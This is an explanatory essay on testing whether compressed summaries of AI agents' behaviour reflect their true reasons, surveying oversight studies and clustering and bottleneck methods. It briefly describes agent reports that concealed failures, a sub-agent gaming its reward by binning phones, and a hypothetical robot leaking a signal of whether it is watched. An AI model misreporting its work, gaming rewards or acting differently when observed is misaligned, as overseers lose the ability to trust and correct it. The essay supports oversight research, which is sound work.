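# Testing whether a compressed summary of an AI agent's actions reflects the agent's reasons

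## What a compressed summary is and what would make it faithful

An AI agent is a program that works on a task through a series of actions, such as turning a robot's wheels, editing a file or clicking on a web page, and chooses each new action based on the result of the last one. A compressed summary is anything shorter that stands in for the full record of those actions, such as a category label, a number from a learned table, a plan or a paragraph of report. People who supervise agents read summaries because the full record is too long. This is safe only to the extent that the summary reflects what made the agent act as it did. Researchers have several ways to build and check such summaries, though most of these researchers had other goals, such as controlling robots, transferring skills from one task to another, or understanding neural networks in general.

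A robot that cleans an office at night can serve as an example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, used the same fictional robot. Its job includes throwing away rubbish and setting aside anything that may belong to somebody, so it throws away a stray candy wrapper but sets aside a stray phone.

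At each moment the robot receives an observation (a camera image, the weight in its gripper, its battery charge) and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard notation for agents that learn from reward. A deterministic policy π gives one action for each state, π(s) = a, and a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action in that state, π(a|s). The recorded sequence of observations and actions from a night's work is a trajectory.

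An encoder is the part of a model that turns an observation, an internal state or a whole trajectory into a shorter code, which is either one label from a fixed set or a small vector of numbers. Suppose an encoder gives each minute of the robot's eight-hour night one of eight labels. The night becomes 480 labels of three bits each, about as much data as 180 characters of plain text. Somebody then looks at a few examples of label 5 and names it "sorting a desk", which is that person's guess at what the encoder's label stands for.

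A decision factor is a feature of the situation, or of the agent's internal state, whose change would change the action. If a robot puts a wrapper in the bin, but puts the same wrapper aside when it has a coin taped inside, then weight is a decision factor. A recording of the robot's choices can't always show which features are decision factors. If every heavy object in the recording is also dark, weight and colour predict the choices equally well, and only an intervention, a deliberate change to one of them, will separate their effects.

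### How much agents do, and how people review it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works without interruption for a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may well be right, but stepping in depends on users noticing the problem. On Anthropic's API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks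 and 67% on the most complex. All these figures come from one company's traffic, which Claude itself classified. The volume is still large. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people and reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Few watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Afterwards, many treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" (the paper's term) for how it had actually worked, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed. One developer looked only at the plan and the end result and did not care what came between. Another approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that depended on it. Twelve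 of the 17 worked at the interviewers' own company and most handed over only small tasks, so the interviews show that these habits exist but are weak evidence of how common they are.

Reading everything is hardly an option. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, point out that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. (Passi had a hand in the interviews, the fieldwork and this position paper, so their agreement counts for less than three independent findings would.)

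Controlled studies suggest that the short version is often inadequate for the reader. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch, and the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

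Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that operates a web browser. According to the log of one run in the first study, a shopping cart held three items. The participant believed this, but the cart held two. The second study compared condensed displays of finished runs, and participants found the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which gave most emphasis to the overall process. The third study tested a new display organized around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people is a small sample for estimates like these, but participants who accepted a wrong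 answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

One response is to oversee the agent as it works instead of reviewing afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that splits its work into steps the user can inspect and change. The paper reports that its 16 participants caught errors that a later review would have missed, and concludes that oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them. This seems reasonable for a spreadsheet, but it does not help someone who starts a 45-minute run in order to do something else in the meantime. That person will end up reading a short summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of the text that agents write about their own work, raises the more basic question of what such a summary contains.

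### Where the summary sits

How far anyone can trust a summary depends partly on its place in the process that leads to the action.

A compressed summary may be a separate description that somebody produces afterwards from recordings. Examples include cluster labels and surrogates, which are simpler models, such as decision trees, that imitate the agent's behaviour. Producing the description does not change the agent, so it does not reduce the agent's performance. But the agent would have acted the same way if the description had been different, so only a test can connect the description to the agent's behaviour. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of automatic detectors that label agents' runs on arithmetic and chemistry tasks, found labels that satisfied the detector's definition but described the run incompletely or misleadingly.

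A summary may instead be a bottleneck between observation and action. The encoder e turns the observation o into a code, and the policy sees only the code, so a = π(e(o)). Two observations with the same code therefore lead to the same action, or to the same probabilities over actions, and nothing the code leaves out can have influenced the choice. This guarantee covers the code but not its name. If code 5 is named "sorting a desk" but also encodes that a person is in the room, someone reading the name will miss part of what determined the robot's action. This is usually called leakage. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn for similar reasons that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Their example is attention, the weights that set how much a language model draws on each word. Researchers treated these weights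 as built-in explanations until work in 2019 cast doubt on them.

Lastly, the agent may write the account itself, as a plan beforehand or a report afterwards. The model that writes the text may have access to information that no outside observer has. But the reasons given in the text need not be the reasons for the action, and Mitchell and colleagues cite cases where stated reasoning did not reflect what drove the action and where reports concealed failures. A plan can influence later actions, since the agent can usually read it while working. It would be a bottleneck only if the part of the agent that carries it out received no other input.

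Amodei and colleagues looked for ways to train AI agents on objectives that take too long to check often. A person could judge a cleaning robot's work well by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can do that for every training run. One early suggestion of theirs was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent takes a small number of very abstract actions, each covering a long stretch of time, and delegates each one to a sub-agent. The sub-agent earns an artificial reward for completing the action correctly and may delegate further, down to agents that move the wheels. The top-level agent can learn from rare human evaluations because it doesn't have to learn the details, and the sub-agents get frequent rewards from the level above them. The proposal was meant to reduce the human feedback that training needs, but it would also produce a short, readable list of top-level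 actions, such as "empty the bins, sort the desks, mop the kitchen".

The main difficulty, which Amodei and colleagues raise in a footnote, is that sub-agents may take actions that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent's actions may not serve the human's. Suppose the artificial reward for "sort the desks" measures how much bare desk is visible. A sub-agent could then learn to sweep phones into the bin. "Sort the desks" would be a true and complete account of what the top-level agent chose, but it would leave out why the phone is gone, because the sub-agent also acts on its own observations and reward. Amodei and colleagues proposed this as a research direction and ran no experiment on it.

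### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Three properties of a summary are easy to confuse. Behavioural fidelity is how often the summary correctly predicts the agent's actions in a given set of situations. Faithfulness is how well it identifies the factors that actually determined the agent's decisions, rather than things that merely correlate with them. Plausibility is how convincing human readers find it.

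Suppose the robot sorts the items on a desk by weight alone, putting aside anything over 50 grams and binning anything lighter. In this office, people leave phones and half-full drink cans to the right of the keyboard, and letters, banknotes and wrappers to the left. Consider three one-line summaries of what the robot does.

- "It puts aside whatever lies to the right of the keyboard." This predicts nearly every choice on record. Nobody would believe it, and it is not the reason. Move a phone to the left and the prediction fails.
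- "It puts aside things that look as if they belong to somebody." This is what the designers hoped for and it is easy to believe. It is wrong about the cans the robot keeps and the letters and banknotes it throws away.
- "It goes by weight." This names the decision factor. An office manager who expects ownership to matter will find it hard to credit, and without a threshold or a direction it doesn't predict what will happen to the next object.

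One objection to the last case is that an explanation needs some fidelity to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which implies that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. "It goes by weight" is not ruled out, because it is too vague to yield any decision. "It puts aside anything over 500 grams" would be ruled out, although it names the right factor. The other half of the assumption, that matching predictions imply matching reasoning, looks weaker. Two sorting procedures can return the same list by different steps, and the keyboard rule matches the robot on almost every recorded desk. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the merit of the assumption for later discussion.

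The insistence on keeping faithfulness and plausibility apart goes back to their paper, though they credit the distinction itself to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). Their worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They concluded from this that a test of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) they went further and called the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

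They also ruled out a subtler kind of evidence, that people do better at their task when they have the explanation. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misstated what the model had relied on. Similarly, in the studies of human review, a display that helped people catch more errors would be worth having, but its success would not show that it reflected the agent's reasons.

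Strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will not match that reasoning on some inputs. They therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or within a given region of inputs. Compressed summaries need this graded standard more than most explanations do, since 180 characters cannot hold every reason behind a night's cleaning. A useful claim about the eight labels would be limited, for instance that they reflect the robot's reasons for what it does at desks but are unreliable when people are around.

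### Why the agent acted, and why things turned out as they did

"Why did the robot do that?" can be a request for the robot's reason for acting or for the causes of what happened. Suppose a robot turned left at a junction because its battery was low and the charger was that way. The floor to the left was wet, so the robot skidded and knocked over a bucket. The turn and the wet floor both caused the accident, but the wet floor was not a reason for the turn, since the robot had not yet seen it. On many other nights, the low battery leads to the same turn and no accident follows.

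One can find the reason for an action by varying features of the state and watching the policy's choice, π(a|s), but finding what an outcome depended on requires varying the action at some step and watching the final result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, noted that existing methods for explaining how an agent chooses its actions could not capture how much those actions mattered to the final result, and built a statistical model to do so. *StateMask* (2023) takes a more direct approach, training a second network to make the agent act at random at some steps without lowering the final reward. The critical steps are the ones this network cannot randomize.

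A list of critical steps shows an overseer with only ten minutes where to look, but it contains no decision factors. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions or a single action. Users of a method in any of these categories may still be unclear about which "why" it answers. Dissanayake and colleagues measured an outcome, whether people repaired faulty code, which someone can do well without knowing why the agent wrote the faulty line.

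## Grouping an agent's states and episodes into a few codes

One way to get the eight labels for the cleaning robot's night is to record what happens inside the trained agent, without changing it, and have a clustering algorithm group similar records. This takes five steps.

1. Run the agent many times and save a record of each moment. This is usually a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes on the way from observation to action, but it can also be a stretch of trajectory or something the agent wrote.
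2. Shorten the lists. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps the first few.
3. Cluster the shortened lists, so that each record gets a group number.
4. Decide on the number of groups, often after trying several.
5. Look at some members of each group and name it.

A standard algorithm for the third step is k-means. Given records x₁, …, xₙ, it looks for k centres μ₁, …, μₖ, and assigns each record i to a centre c(i), so as to minimise

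J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²,

the total squared distance between the records and their own centres. It starts from k guessed centres, assigns every record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its records, and repeats until nothing changes. Neither move can increase J, so the procedure always stops, but it may stop short of the lowest possible J. A different random seed gives different starting centres and sometimes different final groups, so it's worth running the algorithm several times to see which groups come back.

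The layer determines which moments count as alike. A layer near the input still holds much of what the camera saw, while the last layer before the output mostly holds the information needed to choose an action, so clusters from the last layer tend to follow the action more closely. The distance measure matters just as much. If the robot's records give weight in grams and battery charge as a fraction between 0 and 1, k-means will group moments by weight, but if weight is in kilograms, it will group them by battery charge. Scaling every list to length one removes differences in overall size, so the squared distance depends only on the angle θ between two lists: ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ. Shortening the lists by discarding directions with little variation could also remove a decision factor, such as a faint signal that somebody is in the room.

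Minimising J can't determine the number of clusters, k, because the lowest achievable J keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero when every record has its own centre. Silhouette analysis is a common alternative. For each record, it takes the mean distance a to the rest of its cluster and the mean distance b to the nearest other cluster, and computes (b − a)/max(a, b), which is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. To explain a robot's strategy to people before they work with it, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used silhouette analysis on 500 simulated runs in which three agents crossed each other's paths, and arrived at three strategies. They described each strategy by finding states that every run in the cluster passed through and having ChatGPT write the text linking those states. The silhouette score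 only measures how well the clusters separate, so a high score doesn't mean that the agent treats the clusters differently.

### Using a cluster to find a fault

Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, applied these steps to Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car must get out of a valley to a goal on the right-hand hill. If the car has too little energy to climb directly, it must first go up the left hill to gain more. They ran a trained policy from 100 starting states and saved the 64 numbers in its second-to-last layer at every step. Because 13 principal components accounted for 99.9% of the variance, they reduced the 64 numbers to 13, using PaCMAP rather than the principal components themselves. PaCMAP tries to preserve both close and distant relationships in the data. Their clustering algorithm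 then cut each trajectory where it changed sharply and grouped the segments that had enough close neighbours.

That algorithm, TRACLUS, doesn't take the number of clusters as an input. The number depends on how close segments must be to count as neighbours and how many neighbours are required. Remman and Lekkas got 17 clusters without the reduction step and 42 with it. The policy was the same in both cases, so the number of clusters depends on the analysis as well as the policy. They preferred the 42 because at least one of the 17 mixed three different behaviours, but they left explaining why the reduction helped to future work. The algorithm also set many segments aside as noise, which they later assigned to nearby clusters.

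The clusters helped Remman and Lekkas find states where the policy could be improved. In one cluster the car accelerated to the right, which they read as the behaviour of a car with enough energy to reach the goal. But in one run that began there, the car soon accelerated to the left and rolled back, so they suspected that the policy was mistaken about that region. They repeated the run from the same start but forced the first action to be full acceleration to the left, and the total reward rose from 17 to 22. The car loses one point per time step, so it must have arrived five steps sooner. In a second region, forcing three steps of acceleration to the right raised the reward from 37 to 41.

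Each test used a single starting state. The tests support the claim that the policy acted badly there, judged by the outcome, but they do not show whether it accelerated right because the car seemed to have enough energy. One could test this by starting the car with slightly more and slightly less speed and checking whether the cluster and the action both change where the energy becomes sufficient. Remman and Lekkas also concede that in a task this simple, somebody who knew the physics could have found the faults without clusters.

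### Turning speech into moves

Clustering can also create a list of actions for an agent that lacks one. In the party game Werewolf, two players are secretly Werewolves and try to eliminate the others, who try to identify them and vote them out. Much of the play is conversation, but the algorithms that solve games like poker need a finite list of actions.

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play 1,000 games of Werewolf against itself. Each time it spoke, the model wrote three strategically different statements, and one, picked at random, was used in the game. A separate embedding model turned each statement into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for statements of similar meaning. K-means then grouped the statements made in each role. The researchers replaced each statement with its group number to make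 a simplified version of the game, which they could solve approximately with counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm used for poker. They then fine-tuned the language model to prefer statements from groups that did well in the simplified game, and repeated the process.

In the first cycle, Xu and colleagues interpreted the Werewolves' three clusters as hiding one's role, pretending to be a villager with special powers, and giving oneself away by accident. The accidental confessions later disappeared, and new clusters contained fabricated evidence and defences of the other Werewolf. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent was covering more and more strategies. The number of clusters is no evidence of that, because they chose it themselves. They used three clusters for the Werewolves and two for each other role in the first cycle, then added one to each in every later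 cycle. The win rate is better evidence that the agent improved. Its win rate as the Werewolves against the final version of the agent rose from 54% to 73% over three cycles, although the error ranges are wide.

These clusters summarise what players say. A Werewolf that keeps quiet to protect its partner may well get the same cluster number as one that keeps quiet because it has no better idea. This hardly matters in a system built to win games, but it would matter to someone using the numbers to learn why the agent spoke as it did.

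### Comparing clusters with labels people can read

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) clustered the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b as it reasoned. The model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a small text map, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers split this reasoning into 153,622 sentences and averaged the layer 15 hidden states over each one, which gave a vector of 2,880 numbers per sentence. They sampled 25,000 sentences, reduced their vectors to 100 principal components (78% of the variance), scaled each reduced vector to length one and grouped them into 12 clusters with k-means.

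They also tried HDBSCAN, an algorithm that can leave records unassigned, and it left out 77% of the sentences. This suggests that most sentences did not belong to a clear group. K-means assigns every record to a group, so it will divide the data into 12 parts whether or not there are 12 distinct groups.

Could the clusters have names? A language model had separately labelled the sentences by function: reading the map, solving, checking, or concluding. To compare the labels L with the clusters C, Okcu and colleagues used normalised mutual information. Mutual information,

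I(C; L) = Σ p(c, l) log [p(c, l) / (p(c) p(l))],

is the amount by which knowing a sentence's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p log p. A common way to normalise is to divide by the average of the two entropies, 2I(C; L)/(H(C) + H(L)), which gives 0 if clusters and labels are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

The result was 0.131. If there were only two clusters and two labels, all equally common, a value of 0.131 would mean that someone guessing the label from the cluster would be right 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

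Two limitations may partly explain the low score. With twelve equally common clusters and four equally common labels, the score could reach only about 0.72, even if every cluster contained just one label. Some labels were also wrong. When the researchers checked them against 152 sentences they had labelled themselves, 91% of the "concluding" labels were right, but only 32% of the "checking" labels were. Neither limitation seems big enough for 0.131 to count as a good match, so Okcu and colleagues were sensible to refer to the clusters by number.

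Clusters that match one set of labels poorly can still be meaningful. The researchers repeatedly forced the model to answer partway through its reasoning, and noted the point after which its preferred move no longer changed. Cluster C10 accounted for 14.0% of the sentences at that point, compared with 5.9% of sentences at matched positions in the same reasoning. C10 may track something that none of the four labels describes.

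### Codes the agent learns for itself

Clustering comes after training. Vector quantisation makes the model use the codes while it learns, which might make them cleaner. The encoder produces a vector x, and the model replaces it with the nearest entry in a codebook, a table of learned vectors c₁, …, cₖ. The assignment works as in k-means, but the model learns the entries along with its other parameters, and later parts of the model receive the chosen entry instead of x. Several papers had suggested that such codes are easier to interpret.

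Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. They studied IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and describes each image with a combination of codes from a codebook of 512. They recorded 714 episodes of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. For each code, they used Grad-CAM to produce heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced some part of a network. They discarded the heat maps that were blank, which were about 90% of the total. They then cropped the areas highlighted by the remaining heat maps, ran the crops through an image classifier, and measured how similar the classifier's internal representations were for crops with the same code.

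For most codes, the cutouts were hardly more alike than cutouts chosen at random. A few codes corresponded to something, such as stone, grass or water, but even these had exceptions. Eaton and colleagues suggest that this is because IRIS learns to rebuild the whole image from all its codes together, and the vector behind each code already contains information from the whole image, so training doesn't push the model to reserve one code for water.

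These results come from one agent, one game and one codebook. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, so its similarity scores may be unreliable for game images, although the researchers also found the cutouts mixed when they looked at them. They noticed that the heat maps for a given code tended to fall on the same region of the image. A code might therefore refer fairly consistently to a position, which a search for objects would miss. Even a perfect code for water would describe only what the agent saw, which isn't necessarily why it moved.

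### Starting from readable categories

The opposite approach starts with categories people already understand and keeps those that pass testing. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 published trajectories and analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 language models and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). A language model labelled each of 947,383 steps with categories from an existing list, such as planning, reasoning and executing. The researchers computed 211 features from these labels, for instance how often planning follows an evaluation. A word-counting program supplied another 107 features of the agents' language.

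After subtracting the estimated effects of task and harness, they put the 318 features through three tests.

- A feature had to give similar averages in two random halves of a model's runs on the same task, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.7. This left 179.
- Models that scored high on one task had to tend to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118.
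- At least 10% of the feature's variation had to lie between models. This left 79.

Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores that would explain why features rise and fall together. Each model gets a score on every factor, instead of being sorted into a group as in clustering. The researchers compared the data with 500 sets of random numbers and kept only the factors that were stronger than nearly all their random counterparts. Six remained, which they afterwards named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

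The whole analysis was rerun 12 times, each time without one type of task, to check the factors. The planful and deliberate factors, which come from the step labels, returned almost unchanged every time. The language features produced four factors again in only six of the reruns, and the absolutist factor was the least stable.

The underlying labels are less reliable. A human annotator labelled 56 steps, and agreement with the model was 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the two labels that "planful" and "deliberate" mostly depend on. The model found planning in 22 of the steps and the human in 11. These figures are rough because they come from only 56 steps, but they show how a factor can be very stable and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Reruns with the same annotator can't reveal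 this, because the annotator makes the same mistakes each time.

The names can mislead even where the measurement is sound. A model scores high on "responsible" if it writes words like "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", which someone choosing an agent to run a payroll would probably not guess from the name.

### What a name adds, and how to check it

A shared cluster number means only that certain records lie close together for a given layer, distance measure and seed. Naming the cluster also implies something about records that nobody has looked at. If label 5 means "sorting a desk", then the next minute with label 5 should show the robot at a desk, and most minutes with other labels should not.

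A cluster's name can imply something false. Okcu and colleagues found four clusters that were unusually common in sentences where the model's preferred move changed, and concluded that these clusters go with revising a decision, for better or worse. Naming them "noticing a mistake" would imply that they are common when a good move replaces a bad one and less common when a bad move replaces a good one. But C10 was 1.59 times as common as expected in the first case and 1.48 times in the second, and C6 was 1.77 and 2.07 times as common.

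That comparison used the same trajectories as the clustering. In a stricter check, researchers fix the encoder and the cluster centres, write down the name with a rule for what counts, and only then collect new episodes. These should be whole new episodes, because neighbouring moments in one episode are often nearly identical. Eaton and colleagues found two codes whose cutouts were extremely consistent whenever the codes appeared together, but they appeared together in only one episode. Leaving out an entire type of situation, as Zhao and colleagues did with tasks, makes the check harder to pass. The people who judge the new cases should know the name but not the cluster numbers, and should also see cases from other clusters, especially the nearest ones.

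Suppose that on a new night 60 minutes get label 5, and the judges agree that the robot is sorting a desk in 54 of them, so the label's name is right 90% of the time. But the judges also find the robot sorting desks in 54 minutes with label 2, and in nearly all of those somebody else is in the room. Anyone who used label 5 to measure the time spent sorting desks would get 60 minutes instead of 108. They would also miss that the encoder separates desk sorting with other people around from desk sorting without them. The labels show only that the robot's hidden state is different when somebody is there, and it would take an experiment to find out whether the robot also handles a phone differently.

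## Making the agent act through its own summary

One way to make sure that an agent uses a code is to give it nothing else to act on. Bottleneck policies, a = π(e(o)), work this way. Shuffling the codes inside such a policy could change what the cleaning robot does, for example by making it throw phones away. The robot doesn't use the labels that k-means gave to its minutes, so shuffling those would not change how it cleans.

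Information theory makes the argument exact. Write O, Z and A for the observation, the code and the action. Information about the room can reach the action only through the code, so

I(O; A) ≤ I(O; Z) and I(O; A) ≤ I(Z; A).

If the robot's actions carry 2 bits of information about the room, the code must carry at least 2 bits about the room and at least 2 bits about the actions. The code must therefore be relevant to the actions unless the robot ignores its surroundings entirely. This argument fails if the policy has a second input, such as its memory of earlier observations.

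These inequalities only set a minimum, so the code may also contain details that the policy ignores, and an overseer could mistake one of them for a reason. An encoder can also make the opposite mistake and give every observation the same code, as happened with a Go-playing agent described later.

### Charging for every bit

The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, discourages unused detail by putting a price on it. The encoder should minimise

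I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y),

where X is the input, Z is the code, Y is what the code should help to predict (for an agent, perhaps the right action), and I is mutual information. The number β sets how many bits about the input one is willing to spend on one bit about Y.

Suppose each object on a desk is heavy or light, dark or pale, and to the left or right of the keyboard, with all eight combinations equally common, and the right action depends only on weight. A code that records all three features scores 3 − β, a code for weight alone scores 1 − β, and a constant code scores 0. The lowest score wins. With β = 2 the scores are 1, −1 and 0, so the weight code wins. With β = 0.5 they are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so the constant code wins, which is one way an encoder can collapse.

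If every heavy object were also dark, a code for colour would score as well as a code for weight. Training might produce either, but a robot with the code for colour really would act on colour.

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and what it saw a moment ago often tells it what it will see next. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, therefore set a budget for a whole episode:

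maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[I(s₁:∞; z₁:∞)] ≤ C.

Here sₜ, aₜ and zₜ are the state, action and code at step t, r is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over episodes, s₁:∞ and z₁:∞ are the full sequences of states and codes, and C is the number of bits the policy may use per episode.

This mutual information is hard to compute, so they work with an upper bound. A second model, m, predicts the next code from the current code and action, and the agent pays only for what m failed to predict. The reward becomes

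r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ [log m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) − log φ(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)],

where φ is the probability that the encoder gives to the code after seeing the new state, and λ is the price per bit. Suppose the encoder gives the code for "still at a desk" a probability of 0.9. If m had given it 0.8, the step costs log₂(0.9/0.8), or about 0.17 bits. If m had given it 0.05, the step costs about 4.2 bits.

An agent can use fewer bits by predicting better, or by behaving so that less happens that it can't predict. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a driver who leaves a larger gap to the car in front and so has less to watch. They wanted policies that are robust and transfer to new tasks, and report up to five times the reward of a standard information bottleneck at the same number of bits. The change in behaviour also matters to an overseer, because the code reflects how the compressed agent acts, which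 may be quite different from how the same agent would act without a limit on bits.

The budget is also an average, so a robot allowed 10 bits a night could use none on 99 nights and 1,000 on the hundredth, which may well be the night somebody wants to know about.

A discrete code limits how much information the encoder can pass on at every step. In *Representation Learning in Deep RL via Discrete Information Bottleneck*, Islam, Zang and colleagues (2023) split the encoder's vector into G parts and replace each part with the nearest of L codebook entries. That allows Lᴳ combinations, or at most G log₂ L bits. They used this to help agents learn despite distractors, such as a television playing behind a robot arm. With 8 parts and 16 entries, the limit would be 32 bits per step, but that still allows over four billion combinations, far too many to name. The method also does not make any single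 part correspond to something a person would recognise.

### Making the code show in behaviour

Another approach lets the policy see the full state but rewards it for choosing actions that reveal a code. In *InfoRL*, Hayat, Singh and Namboodiri (2019) draw a code c at random and give it to the policy along with the state. They point out that the policy could ignore c, so they add a second network that tries to recover c from the state and the action, and they give the policy extra reward when that network succeeds.

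The justification is a lower bound on the information that a trajectory τ carries about the code:

E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ),

where Q(c | τ) is the probability that the second network gives to the true code after seeing the trajectory, and H(c) is the entropy of the code. With four equally likely codes, H(c) is 2 bits. If the network always gives the true code a probability of one half, the first term is −1, so the behaviour carries at least 1 bit about the code. In practice, Hayat and colleagues had the network guess from single state-action pairs, because judging whole trajectories was expensive and would have rewarded the policy too rarely.

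They trained a simulated four-legged robot, giving it a code between 0 and 1 and the same reward for moving away from the start in any direction. The direction it walked came to vary with the code. In other tasks, the code controlled walking speed or which of several equally good goals a robot arm reached for.

In such a policy the code is a reason for the direction, because a different code would have produced a different direction. But the policy also takes the state as input, so the code won't explain why the robot stepped around a chair. The reward for being recognisable may encourage behaviour that only reveals the code. A cleaning robot could turn once on the spot for code 1 and twice for code 2, then clean the same way in both cases, and the second network would recover the code perfectly.

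### Training the code to match named concepts

Unlike these methods, concept bottleneck models give the code a meaning that people can read. They were developed for classifying images. A model first estimates named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predicts the species from those estimates. Grupen's dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), applies the idea to agents that play games together. Each agent's network estimates concepts such as its own position, its teammate's orientation, and whether the teammate is carrying soup. A second part of the network chooses the action from these estimates alone.

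The training loss is

L = L_RL + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(cⱼ, ĉⱼ),

where L_RL is the usual loss for learning from reward, cⱼ is the true value of concept j, which the game supplies, ĉⱼ is the agent's estimate, and Lⱼ measures the error. The weight λ sets how much accurate concepts matter compared with reward. Grupen kept concept errors out of the reward itself, so that agents would not learn to avoid situations where the concepts were hard to estimate.

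With λ at 0.5 or less, these policies earned about as much reward as ordinary ones. Their performance dropped above 0.75, and at 5 or more it fell to zero in all but the simplest environment. Grupen concluded from the similar rewards at low λ that the chosen concepts were sufficient for the tasks. This follows only if the estimates contained nothing besides the concepts, and the loss does not ensure that.

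### How much fits under a name

Ten yes-or-no concepts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so they carry at most 10 bits. But networks usually pass on scores, such as 0.97 for "there is a phone on the desk", because training works better with numbers that can change gradually. Even at 8-bit precision, which is lower than networks ordinarily use, each score has 256 possible values, so ten scores can carry 80 bits. The policy receives all 80, but a person who reads each score as yes or no sees only 10.

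Suppose the robot's encoder gives "phone" a score of 0.97 when the robot is alone and 0.93 when a person is in the room. Both scores correctly indicate a phone, but the policy can still use the difference between them to detect whether somebody is watching.

The training loss hardly discourages this. When a yes-or-no concept is true, the usual loss is −ln ĉ, which is 0.030 for a score of 0.97 and 0.073 for 0.93. With λ = 0.1, the value Grupen used in a cooking game, dropping from the higher score to the lower one adds 0.004 to the total loss. If knowing about the person improves the reward by more than that, training will favour the leak.

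*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which maximises I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ), the information that component j of the code carries about concept j. This makes the component sufficient for the concept but does not penalise it for carrying other information. A component could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

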